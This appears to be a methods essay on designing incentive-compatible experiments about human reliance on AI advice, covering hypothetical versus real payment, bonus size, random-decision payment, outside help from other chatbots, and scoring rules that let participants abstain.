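This explanation works only for amounts that people can picture accurately. Holt and Laury (2002) let participants choose between safer and riskier lotteries, then multiplied the prizes by 20, 50 and 90. People became more cautious as real prizes grew, but multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect. An experimenter who looked only at the smallest amounts might have decided that payment was unnecessary, used large imaginary prizes to study how caution grows with the stakes, and badly underestimated the growth.

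### When "hypothetical" does not mean unpaid

A null result also depends on participants knowing that the money is imaginary. There is now some reason to doubt that they do.

The evidence comes from the dictator game, in which one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. When the money is imaginary, people can look generous for free, so economists expect them to give more. *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) tested this with 1,195 people on Prolific. One group divided a real £1, another had a one-in-ten chance of being paid according to their choice, and the third read that the payment was hypothetical. All three groups gave away about 42p on average.

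The unpaid answers were also less scattered than the paid ones, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. On most measures, the share choosing an equal or nearly equal split was 6 to 10 percentage points higher among unpaid participants. An even split is fair, but it is also easy to choose without much thought. Consistent answers in a study of AI advice are therefore not proof that participants thought carefully, since someone who accepts every recommendation is perfectly consistent.

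The researchers then repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants. This time the group with real money gave £1.57 and the hypothetical group gave £2.05. The lack of a difference at £1 may therefore show only that a real £1 mattered to people about as little as an imaginary one. The two experiments took place four years apart and drew on people of different ages, so the comparison between £1 and £5 is weaker than the comparisons within each experiment. The group with a one-in-ten chance of payment gave £2.12, about as much as the hypothetical group, even though its members could lose real money.

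In another experiment with 299 people, Brañas-Garza and colleagues varied the wording of an unpaid £5 game. Before choosing, participants said how likely they thought it was that anyone would receive real money.

| Instructions | Average stated chance of real money | Expected no real money | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment is "hypothetical" | 30% | under 30% of participants | £1.64 |
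| "Imagine" dividing the money | 40% | 10% | £1.82 |
| The money "is not real" | 10% | 70% | £2.03 |

Carelessness does not explain these answers, since 295 of the 299 participants passed an attention check. The answer slider may explain a little, because it started at zero and participants could not continue without touching it. Anyone sure of getting nothing had to move it and put it back. But everyone used the same slider, and the plainest wording still produced far more zeros than the others.

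Brañas-Garza and colleagues also argue that people gave according to what they believed about the money, regardless of the instructions. The evidence for this is weak because only 24 participants were at least 90% sure of real payment, and the differences in giving between believers and unbelievers were not statistically significant. The effect of the wording is better established because the researchers assigned the wording at random. People who read that the money was not real gave 39p more than those who read that it was hypothetical.

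The same "hypothetical" wording produced an average gift of £1.64 this time, down from £2.05 two weeks earlier. The main difference was the new question about the chance of payment, which may have started people thinking about money.

The confusion matters for the research on patience, because the paper on paid and hypothetical time preferences draws on answers that the 1,195 people who divided the £1 gave earlier in the same session. If most members of the hypothetical group thought they might be paid, the comparison was partly between a sure payment and a possible one. It is hard to tell how much this affected the result. People with a known one-in-ten chance of £5 behaved like the hypothetical group, so a vague hope of payment may not change behavior much either. Still, a study that finds no difference between paid and unpaid choices is weaker evidence than its sample size suggests if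 it did not check whether the unpaid group thought they might be paid.

### The case for relaxing the rule, and the case for keeping it

Gneezy wants to keep payment as the standard in economics but let researchers depart from it when they have good reason. Gneezy's main argument is that money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. A study could then do without payment if it asks whether fairness makes people more generous, but not if it asks how much they give.

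Payment also has drawbacks. The money could have bought a larger and more varied sample, and early-career researchers may not have it. Small payments can reduce effort, so the size of a bonus matters. Complicated payment rules can confuse people. Gneezy cites an experiment by Danz and colleagues in which explaining a popular rule for rewarding honest probability estimates pushed the rate of false reports above 40%. Participants were more truthful when they did not see the payment figures.

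For the Allais paradox, the contradictory lottery choices that Harrison studied, Gneezy and colleagues (2025) report that deviations from expected utility theory increase as the stakes rise. They found that choices over large imaginary prizes were closer to choices over large real prizes than choices over small real prizes were. An experimenter who can afford only small real prizes may therefore get closer to the behavior of interest by using large imaginary ones.

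Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody knows in advance which effects keep their direction when the payment is imagined. In the data-sharing experiment, imagined payment may have given the wrong direction. In the control group, 76.3% of people shared their data. An imagined offer of 5 cents raised this to 78.1%, but a real one lowered it to 72.0%. The drop may be chance, as it did not appear in the transparent version.

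Gneezy acknowledges a less obvious benefit of paying people for their choices, which is that researchers have to write down exactly what each choice leads to. In a questionnaire, researchers can ask whether someone would "rely on" an AI system without deciding what counts as relying. To pay for correct reliance, they must decide which cases have a right answer and what participants know about the AI's accuracy. Hullman and colleagues found that many studies of AI-assisted decisions never settle these questions.

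Gneezy also mentions that 61% of economics experiments replicate, compared with 36% in psychology, and thinks economists' stricter procedures are probably the reason. This is weak support for payment in particular, because the two fields differ in many other ways, including the questions they study and whether they allow researchers to deceive participants.

On balance, the case for a flexible rule is good, but it is weaker for experiments on AI advice. The strongest evidence for unpaid choices comes from questions whose answers people already know. Finding out whether an AI system has misread a particular loan file takes effort, and hypothetical payments are the worst substitute for real ones when a task requires effort.

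The Allais result is open to the same objection. A lottery states its prizes and probabilities in full, so a person can imagine winning a fortune and choose in a few seconds. A participant who imagines being a doctor may feel more cautious, but still has to examine the scan. Imagined stakes could be a fairly good guide to whether people would hand a grave decision to an AI at all, but a poor guide to how thoroughly they would check its answer.

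### Asking about AI advice and using it

Many studies of AI advice ask people what they would do with it. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026), 285 American adults read about other people's financial decisions and the advice those people had received. Each participant rated four pieces of advice, written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community, and earned a flat $3 for a 15-minute survey. The researchers measured "intended reliance" by asking whether participants would feel comfortable following the advice.

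This is a reasonable way to study how advice comes across, but it cannot measure overreliance, and paying participants would not change that. Kapadia and colleagues checked the original recommendation for accuracy and kept it the same in every version, so participants had no bad advice to reject. Their statistical model explained 82.9% of the variation in intended reliance, mostly from participants' other ratings, and trust was the strongest predictor. But when someone rates the same text on trust and then on willingness to follow it, the two answers are likely to agree whatever that person would do with real savings.

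In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants had to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When an AI chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. Because one choice was a mistake, the researchers could measure both how much the advice helped and how much it harmed.

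Several experiments have asked people which kind of advice they prefer and also observed how they use it. In Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice...*, participants forecast geopolitical events. They preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In a second study, participants liked a combination of the two best. None of these preferences affected how far participants moved their forecasts toward the advice. That depended on how far the advice was from their first estimate and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

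Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, found a similar gap between preference and reliance among 216 people on Prolific. Participants diagnosed heart disease or predicted football results, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. An expert, an algorithm or both together had selected the information each AI system used. The 109 participants who chose the method themselves liked the combination best and the algorithm alone least. The other 107 were randomly assigned a method and relied on the AI to about the same extent whichever one they got. Letting people choose their method made no difference to reliance either.

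The choice between methods did not predict reliance, though with about 36 people per method, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. It does rule out the explanation an economist would consider first, that nothing depended on the preferences people expressed. People who chose a method got advice from the model they had picked, and each correct answer earned 20p. The average participant made £9.63, nearly half of it from the bonus.

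A likelier reason is that the two tasks involve different comparisons. Someone choosing an adviser sees the options side by side, and "expert and algorithm together" sounds better than either alone. Someone using an adviser has to decide between one recommendation and their own first answer. Paying people for their choice of adviser would make them choose more carefully, but it still wouldn't measure how they use the advice.

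The way researchers measure attitudes to algorithms may even reverse their conclusions. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2025) describes a conflict between earlier studies. In studies where people predicted an outcome from several clues, participants preferred the algorithm until they learned how the forecasts had turned out, and then preferred human judgment. Studies where people extended a series of past values found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets suggested that the reversal could be due to a difference in method, since the first group of studies asked people to choose between forecasts and the second measured how they used advice.

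A scenario study is therefore suited to questions about opinions, such as whether patients would accept an AI's involvement in their care. To measure reliance, an experiment needs participants who use the advice, and advice that is sometimes wrong. Not paying for correct answers is a less serious flaw than lacking either of these. The maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues paid a flat fee and still revealed something about reliance. But without payment for correct answers, a reviewer cannot tell whether participants erred because they didn't care or because they misjudged the advice, particularly if checking it is tedious.

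Experiments should therefore pay for performance by default on the final decision in each case. Gneezy suggests paying for the main behavior and leaving secondary measures unpaid, which fits these experiments well. Trust ratings and questions about attitudes to risk can stay unpaid, which keeps the instructions short. Questions about money itself are an exception, such as what people would pay for access to the AI or how a penalty for errors would affect them.

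If an experiment includes imagined stakes, the instructions have to separate them from the real ones. A participant who reads "imagine that you are a doctor and a wrong answer harms your patient" may wonder whether a wrong answer also reduces their fee. Writing "your answers will not change how much you are paid" is safer than calling the stakes hypothetical. A comprehension question before the first case can show how many participants understood.

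## Deciding how much to pay

Paying people more for correct answers usually makes them try harder, but it often doesn't make them more accurate, and in some experiments it made them less accurate. So if five cents is too little to make anyone read a loan file twice, a larger payment may get people to reread it without improving their answers.

### What extra effort can achieve

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) explains this by comparing a participant, who turns mental effort and know-how into answers, to a factory, which turns labor and capital into goods. Money can increase effort within minutes, but know-how takes days or years to build up, so it hardly changes during an experiment. Extra effort therefore helps only people who already have the necessary know-how, and only in tasks that leave room for improvement.

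Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by Libby and Lipe in which participants studied 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a company. Some received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered correctly, with a $5 bonus for the five best performers. The second group worked about three minutes longer. The incentives raised the average from 9.8 to 12.0 items when participants had to recall them unaided, but only from 15.8 to 16.3 when they had to recognize them on a list. Extra time helps people recall more items, but it helps less with recognition because people mostly recognize an item at once or not at all.

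Extra effort also helps some people more than others. Awasthi and Pratt paid participants $2.42 for each judgment problem they solved, and the error rate fell only from 46% to 41%. Among participants who did well on a test of perceptual ability, however, it fell from 44% to 21%.

In the study closest to AI advice, payment slightly reduced accuracy. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades which of them had won honors. They gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents per prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The money made them try harder, but they used the effort to replace good advice with their own judgment, which is underreliance. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth suggest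 that researchers try to replicate results like this one.

Payment had the opposite effect in experiments where people bet on which of two lights would come on. If the red light comes on 60% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on red every time, but people often bet on green as well, perhaps to relieve the boredom. When they earned more for correct bets, they chose red more often. Unlike the bettors, people with a list of grades had something to reason about, so they could hope to beat the formula. Participants in AI-advice experiments are more like the people with the grades, because they usually have a file or an image to study.

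### A month's income for a correct answer

Most earlier experiments on reasoning errors had compared no payment with a small one. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) also tested a much larger payment, with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of a different type with a chance of a bonus. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) for some students and 13,000 ($130) for others. The median student's income was 12,000 shillings a month. The researchers picked one of the two later questions at random and paid the bonus if the student had answered it correctly.

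The questions tested four well-known errors. One is base-rate neglect, in which people ignore how rare something is. In one example, 1% of women in a screening program have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a much higher figure. Another task shows four cards and asks which ones a person must turn over to check a rule. Students answered both problems in an abstract version and a more familiar one, such as checking the ages of drinkers in a bar.

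The third task was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. The fourth measured anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate.

| Task | Seconds per question, small and large bonus | Correct with no bonus | Correct with small bonus | Correct with large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 157 and 213 | 34% | 38% | 48% |
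| Base rates, abstract | 303 and 445 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, familiar | 369 and 560 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 and 227 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, familiar | 106 and 135 | 53% | 59% | 62% |

On average, students took 39% longer with the large bonus than with the small one. Their accuracy improved significantly only on the reflection test. On the anchoring questions they took longer (121 seconds instead of 98), but the irrelevant number influenced them just as much.

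Enke and colleagues can rule out that the large bonus improved accuracy by more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the two abstract tasks. The results are less certain for the familiar versions, where the bonus could have improved accuracy by as much as 14 points on the card task and 18 on the base-rate task.

A question from the reflection test suggests that money helped more there because people could correct their mistakes by checking their answers. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 shillings for the ball. But then the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120, so anyone who checks sees that 10 is wrong. Finding the correct answer, 5 shillings, takes only school arithmetic.

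Checking helps much less with the cancer question. Out of every 100 women, about 0.8 have cancer and test positive, and about 9.5 are healthy and test positive. The answer is therefore 0.8 divided by 10.3, or about 8%. A student who does not know to set the problem up this way can look at "80%" for ten minutes without finding anything wrong with it. Enke and colleagues conclude that many of these errors persist because people don't know the right way to approach the problem. Their evidence that the tasks differ in this way is only suggestive, though, since they could not show that scores improved more on the reflection test than on the familiar versions of the other two tasks.

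Within each level of pay, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. The large bonus made students spend 72 seconds longer on average, so one would expect only a small improvement. It did not make them more confident in their answers. They were already very confident, which may be another reason they did not improve, since people who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to look for the mistake.

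Before seeing these results, 68 researchers and Harvard students predicted that accuracy would rise by about 25% from no bonus to the small bonus, and by another 25% from the small bonus to the large one. A reviewer who rejects a study of AI advice because "people would get it right if it mattered" is probably also overestimating how much higher stakes improve accuracy.

However, the experiment cannot show that a few cents are enough, because even the small bonus was worth about 1% of a month's income, or $30 for someone who earns $3,000 a month. The comparison with no bonus is also weak because the unpaid questions always came first. In the studies that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, introducing a small payment changed behavior more often than increasing an existing one.

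### Choices that change as the stakes grow

Large payments matter more for choices that depend on what people want than for problems they have to work out. The standard example is the lottery experiment in Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Participants made ten choices between a safe lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that paid $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of each lottery's higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Someone who cares only about average winnings would choose the safe lottery four times.

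| Prizes | Safe choices, real money | Safe choices, imagined money |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.2 | not tested |
| 20 times larger | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| 50 times larger | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 90 times larger | 7.2 | 5.3 |

With the largest prizes, the risky lottery paid $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who faced this choice refused the risky lottery until the $346.50 was certain.

Harrison and colleagues objected that participants had always faced the small prizes before the large ones, so the order could have exaggerated the effect. In a follow-up, Holt and Laury (2005) gave new participants only one set of prizes each. When the prizes were 20 times larger, the number of safe choices still rose from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with imagined money.

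The ultimatum game shows that the range of stakes matters too. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. People often reject unfair offers, and earlier experiments found little difference between stakes of $10 and $100. But proposers seldom make very unfair offers, so those experiments gave few chances to see how people respond to them.

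*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used a design that produced more low offers and raised the stakes much further. As the sum grew, people became less likely to reject the same percentage split, and the rejection rate approached zero. Turning down a 20% offer costs $2 when the sum is $10 and $200 when it is $1,000. So a designer who multiplies a bonus by ten and sees no change has not shown that stakes are irrelevant.

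Players have little to work out in either game. They know what each option pays, and larger sums make it more expensive to take risks freely or punish unfairness. Some reliance on AI advice may be similar. A participant may reject good advice because she likes to decide for herself, or accept doubtful advice to save time. Larger payments should change her behavior in both cases, because she stands to lose more money. If she accepts wrong advice because she cannot tell that it is wrong, larger payments should have little effect.

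### Payments that are too small or too large

A very small bonus may be worse than none. In one experiment in Gneezy and Rustichini's *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), 160 Israeli students each received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an aptitude test. The students were in four groups, three of which also earned money for each correct answer.

| Bonus per correct answer | Average correct answers (of 50) |
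|---|---|
| None | 28.4 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 |

Psychologists call this crowding out, because a payment can displace people's existing reasons for doing something well. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any offer of money makes people see the task as paid work, and that 0.1 shekel is poor pay. They found the same pattern among pairs of teenagers collecting donations for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those offered 1% of the total collected 154, and those offered 10% collected 219.

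Experimenters can easily overlook this effect. In another part of the study, 53 students earned 1 shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave and could choose to give the test-taker 0.1 shekel of it as a bonus. Forty-six did, which cost them money and probably also lowered the test-taker's score.

The 3-cent bonus is uncomfortably close to what many studies of AI advice pay, but the evidence that it did harm is weak. The difference from no bonus was significant only at the 10% level, and much of it came from people who seem to have given up. Eleven of the 40 participants offered 3 cents had fewer than 16 correct answers, including eight who had none, compared with six participants in the group with no bonus. Without these low scorers, the averages were 33.1 with no bonus and 30.7 with the 3-cent bonus, a difference that could be chance.

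Scores also varied at least as much between people as between payments. In a reanalysis that Decision Science News quotes, Rydval and Ortmann point out that the largest gap between the payment groups' median scores was 13 answers. Among participants who earned 1 shekel per answer, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was also 13.

Crowd workers may be less put off by a few cents, since they are used to very small payments. But the students were also paid to attend, and the drop still occurred. A designer who can afford only a tiny bonus should compare it with a flat fee in a pilot, looking especially at how many participants stop trying.

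When payments are very large, people can choke under pressure, performing worse because so much depends on doing well. *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) tested this in rural India, where 87 people played six games of skill, memory and puzzle-solving. A "very good" result in a game earned up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the player's group. Average spending per person in rural areas was about 495 rupees a month, so someone in the highest-paid group who did very well at all six games would have earned almost five months' spending.

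Players reached the "very good" level in 26% of games when playing for 4 rupees, 22% for 40 rupees and 6% for 400 rupees. In one puzzle, which involved fitting nine pieces into a frame, nobody playing for 400 rupees reached that level.

Ariely and colleagues then gave 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two simpler tasks and paid up to $30 or up to $300 for each. At the higher rate, the students were faster at alternately pressing two computer keys but worse at finding pairs of numbers that added up to 10. Pressing the keys required only effort, while finding the pairs also required thought.

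An audience can have a similar effect. Students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of three word puzzles in private and 0.67 in front of other participants, although they earned 33 cents per solved puzzle either way.

Enke and colleagues saw no clear sign of choking, even with bonuses above a month's income. This may be because their students had plenty of time, while the puzzle in India and the addition task had strict time limits. Few online experiments will pay enough for choking to be a serious risk. Choking becomes more likely if a study combines an unusually large bonus with a short time limit. If participants in such a study accept more wrong advice when the stakes are high, panic could be the reason.

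### Paying for every decision or for one at random

An experimenter can pay 5p for each correct answer in 20 decisions or, like Lu and Yin, pick one decision at random and pay a larger sum, such as £1, if it was correct. The £1 prize does not make careful work more profitable, because each correct answer still earns 5p on average. A reviewer should therefore divide the advertised prize by the number of decisions.

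Random payment also keeps participants from spreading their risk across decisions, as they can when every decision counts. If a participant thinks that she is right 70% of the time and that the AI is right either 50% or 90% of the time, relying on the AI for half of the cases protects her from a very bad total. If only one decision counts, she wins either £1 or nothing, and splitting the cases this way no longer reduces her risk. Random payment also keeps her from deciding partway through that she has earned enough and can relax.

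Camerer and Hogarth thought in 1999 that paying for every decision and paying for a random subset were roughly equivalent for simple choices, but that nobody had examined the question carefully enough. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016) later reviewed the evidence and concluded that paying for a random subset usually works at least as well. Random payment is therefore a reasonable default for AI-advice experiments, as long as the experimenter tells participants about it before they begin and uses a comprehension question to check that they understand it. If participants are meant to learn from the payments as they go, the experimenter has to pay for each decision.

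It is less certain that an experimenter can safely pay only a few participants. In the dictator games of Brañas-Garza and colleagues, people with a one-in-ten chance of receiving £5 behaved like people dividing imaginary money. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* describes a more demanding test of such schemes. The test uses Holt and Laury's lotteries because larger real prizes are known to change how people choose between them, whereas even a useless payment scheme would appear to work in a task where money makes no difference.

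### Dividing the money between base pay and bonus

Two experiments can pay the same on average but give participants very different incentives to be careful. Suppose a typical participant in a ten-minute study gets 14 of 20 decisions right and earns £1.50, or £9 an hour.

| Base pay | Bonus per correct answer | Pay for 10 correct | Pay for 14 correct | Pay for 17 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1.22 | 2p | £1.42 | £1.50 | £1.56 |
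| 66p | 6p | £1.26 | £1.50 | £1.68 |
| 10p | 10p | £1.10 | £1.50 | £1.80 |

Raising the score from 14 to 17 earns 6p in the first design and 30p in the last. At £9 an hour, 30p pays for two minutes of extra work, or six seconds per decision. So even when nearly all of the pay is in the bonus, participants have little reason to study a difficult case. Under that design, someone who tries hard but does badly also earns much less than the advertised hourly rate, which is unfair and may break the platform's rules.

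Asking each participant for fewer decisions can help more. If the last design had 10 decisions instead of 20, the bonus could rise from 10p to 20p on the same budget. The same improvement in accuracy would then pay for 12 extra seconds per decision. But each participant would provide less data, so the experimenter may need to recruit more people.

Researchers may do better to spend some of the money on practice. Camerer and Hogarth estimate that one session of experience with a task has about the same effect as at least tripling the pay. Practice cases with feedback could teach participants what the AI's mistakes look like, which a bonus cannot do. But practice would not suit a study of first-time users, because the participants would no longer be inexperienced.

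### When a bonus pays for outside help

A bonus for accuracy pays for correct answers however participants get them. In online experiments, they can look up a loan in a public dataset or paste the question into another AI system. A larger bonus gives them more reason to do this, as well as more reason to work carefully.

Suppose a participant values her time at 0.25p a second and needs 12 seconds to consult a chatbot about one case, which costs her 3p. If a correct answer earns 6p, the chatbot has to improve her chance of being right by 50 percentage points for consulting it to be worthwhile. If a correct answer earns £1, an improvement of 3 points is enough. She can save time by pasting in all 20 cases together. If that takes a minute, the cost is 0.75p per case, and at 6p per correct answer she needs an improvement of 12.5 points.

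Outside help can make the measured reliance meaningless. If the experiment's AI gives wrong advice and a participant follows another chatbot that gives the right answer, she appears to have spotted the error herself, although she relied entirely on AI. If both systems make the same mistake, her answer counts as overreliance even though she tried to check the advice.

Outside help is especially troublesome in an experiment that compares small and large bonuses. If more people seek it for the large bonus, overreliance may fall and decision times may rise, just as they would if people were thinking harder. The researchers could then wrongly conclude that higher stakes make people better at judging AI advice.

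The best protection against outside help is to use cases that participants cannot look up and that other AI systems do not solve easily. Researchers can try the cases on several chatbots before the study. They can also record when participants leave the page or copy text, though neither measure will detect someone using a phone. Including an obscure question that hardly anyone could answer unaided can help estimate how common outside help is. Asking participants afterwards may also work if the instructions promise that an honest answer will not affect their pay. A short time limit makes it harder to get outside help, but also harder to check the advice carefully. For an expensive comparison of stakes, running at least part of the study in a supervised laboratory may be worthwhile.

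Forbidding outside help isn't always right. An office worker who doubts an AI's answer may well ask another AI, and an experiment meant to describe office work could allow this and record it. The researchers would then be measuring reliance on all the advice the participant used, and would need to say so.

### What larger payments should do to reliance on AI

These experiments suggest that a larger bonus will reduce overreliance when participants can check the advice but otherwise wouldn't bother, as it did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The same is probably true when participants have a summary alongside the original document, or a calculation they know how to redo.

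When participants don't know enough to check the advice, as with laypeople looking at a chest X-ray, more money should mostly make them slower. It might also lower their accuracy if it makes them trust their own impressions over advice that is usually better, as happened with the formula for predicting honors. A study should therefore report how often participants reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice. Otherwise, a bonus that makes people reject more advice, both correct and wrong, would look like an improvement.

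Paying laypeople more therefore cannot make them stand in for experts. A doctor has more at stake than a crowd worker and more knowledge to act on a doubt. Even if a £5 bonus has no effect on how laypeople use advice about X-rays, doctors might respond strongly to higher stakes, much as the more able participants in Awasthi and Pratt's study halved their errors while the others hardly improved. To find out how stakes affect doctors, researchers need either participants who can read an X-ray or a task in which laypeople know as much about the cases as doctors know about theirs.

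## Scoring answers when participants may say "I don't know"

A loan officer who cannot decide on an application can ask for more documents or pass the file to a colleague. An experiment that requires participants to answer every question cannot show whether AI advice makes people answer when they would otherwise have held back. Researchers can instead let participants abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Whether abstaining is a good choice then depends on the scoring rule, the formula that turns each response into a payment.

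### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer earns a, a wrong answer loses b, and abstaining earns c. If a participant's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns her an average of

p × a − (1 − p) × b

Answering pays better than abstaining when this is more than c. Rearranging, she should answer only if

p > (b + c)/(a + b)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold.

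| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answer threshold | Average for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% | +0.2 |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 75% | −0.6 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | +0.6 |

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, participants should never abstain, because even a wild guess might earn something. Many experiments on AI advice pay this way, so adding an "I don't know" button to them would only give participants a way to earn less. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked questions about films and paid $0.10 for a correct answer, deducted $0.10 for a wrong one, and paid nothing for "I don't know". Under these payments, participants can expect to earn money by answering only if they are more than 50% likely to be right.

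A 50% threshold is little use when there are only two possible answers. Someone with no idea whether to approve a loan can toss a coin and be right half the time, so under +1/−1/0 she never earns more on average by abstaining. A yes-or-no task needs a higher threshold, such as the 75% that +1/−3/0 produces.

When participants can see AI advice, their best answer may be the AI's. Suppose a participant knows nothing about a question, and the AI is right 60% of the time on questions like it. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" scores 0, she should copy the AI's answer. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, she should say "I don't know." Researchers therefore cannot call her behavior overreliance without knowing the scoring rule and what she knew about the AI's accuracy.

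Choosing wrongly between answering and abstaining costs a participant, on average, (a + b) times the distance between p and the threshold. If a correct answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, a participant who is 60% sure and abstains gives up an average of 20 × 0.1 = 2 cents. Even a well-designed rule therefore gives people little reason to choose carefully when p is near the threshold.

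### When nothing depends on the answer

A flat fee sets a, b and c to zero. Guessing and abstaining then earn the same whatever the participant knows, so there is no threshold. People still abstain, but for reasons the researcher has not controlled.

Some participants will say "I don't know" because they think it is the honest answer, and others because it is quicker than thinking. Crowd workers may avoid it because they fear that a researcher who sees many such answers will think they made no effort and refuse to pay them, and this fear acts like a penalty for abstaining.

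AI advice can change how often participants abstain through any of these motives. Without advice, "I don't know" may be the quickest response to a hard question. When an AI's answer is on the screen, copying it may be just as quick, and some participants may assume that the researcher wants them to use it. If participants then abstained less, that would show that the advice changed what they did, but not that it made them more willing to risk being wrong, because they lost nothing by answering incorrectly.

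### What people do when errors cost more

People withhold more answers when errors cost more. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be right. Then they took the test again for money and could leave questions blank. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten.

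| | Error costs 1 shekel | Error costs 10 shekels |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that maximizes earnings | 50% | 91% |
| Threshold students appeared to use | 61% | 84% |
| Questions answered, of 60 | 30.9 | 26.9 |
| Share of given answers that were right | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| Share of all questions answered correctly | 44.6% | 39.1% |

The last two rows adjust for a difference in how much the two groups knew at the start.

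Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold from the confidence ratings. If a student skipped the questions she had rated 20%, 40% and 55%, and answered those she had rated 60%, 80% and 90%, her threshold lay between 55% and 60%. Real students were less consistent, so Koriat and Goldsmith chose the cutoff that fitted the most responses. These cutoffs predicted 92% of the decisions to answer or abstain. The method gives the highest threshold consistent with a student's choices, so the true thresholds may have been somewhat lower.

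The comparison is imperfect because the students who risked one shekel were paid for 15 randomly chosen questions and the others for every answer they gave. The group with the larger penalty also had more money at stake overall, which may have made them more careful, even though multiplying all the payments by the same number should in theory leave the threshold unchanged.

The larger penalty made the students' answers more reliable but didn't increase their knowledge. They improved their accuracy mostly by leaving out doubtful answers, some of which would have been correct. If a study of AI advice reports accuracy only for the questions people answered, readers could therefore mistake greater caution for better judgment. The study should also report the number of correct answers out of all the questions.

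Exams provide similar evidence with much higher stakes. *Hit or Miss?* (Akyol, Key and Krishna, 2022) uses data from the Turkish university entrance exam to model how students decide whether to answer. It concludes that deducting marks for errors reduces guessing and makes scores considerably more accurate. Women and high-ability students were more risk-averse, but this had little effect on their scores.

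That is reassuring for an examiner who wants to rank students by what they know, but less so for an experimenter who wants to measure abstention itself. Two groups can have nearly the same scores and still differ in how often they say "I don't know", because skipping a question near the threshold lowers the expected score only slightly.

### Why people depart from the threshold

The formula assumes that participants care only about their average earnings, but many people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. If a loss feels λ times as bad as an equal gain feels good, the threshold under +1/−1/0 rises from 50% to λ/(λ + 1), which is 67% for someone with a λ of 2. Under +1/−3/0, the same person's threshold rises from 75% to 86%.

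In *Student Performance and Loss Aversion*, Karle, Engelmann and Peitz (2019) tested this idea with more than 650 students taking an economics exam. Each of the 30 questions had four options and was worth three points for a right answer, one for a blank and none for a wrong answer. To maximize their average score, students should answer when they are more than one-third sure. But if they regard the point for a blank as already theirs, a right answer gains them two points and a wrong one loses them one. The threshold is then λ/(λ + 2), or 50% for a λ of 2.

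Karle and colleagues had measured the students' loss aversion three months earlier, using choices between lotteries. More loss-averse students left more questions blank and scored worse. A separate measure of risk aversion did not predict their behavior. Loss-averse students may also have known less, and the researchers could adjust for ability only with a short reasoning test. They found evidence that loss aversion itself lowered scores among students outside business and economics, but not among business and economics students, who tended to answer nearly every question.

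A participant can also apply the right threshold to a badly wrong estimate of p. In their second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students ordinary questions mixed with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Each right answer earned one shekel and each wrong answer cost one. The students used similar thresholds for both kinds of question, 68% for ordinary and 63% for deceptive. But of the answers they chose to give, 75% were right on the ordinary questions and only 21% on the deceptive ones.

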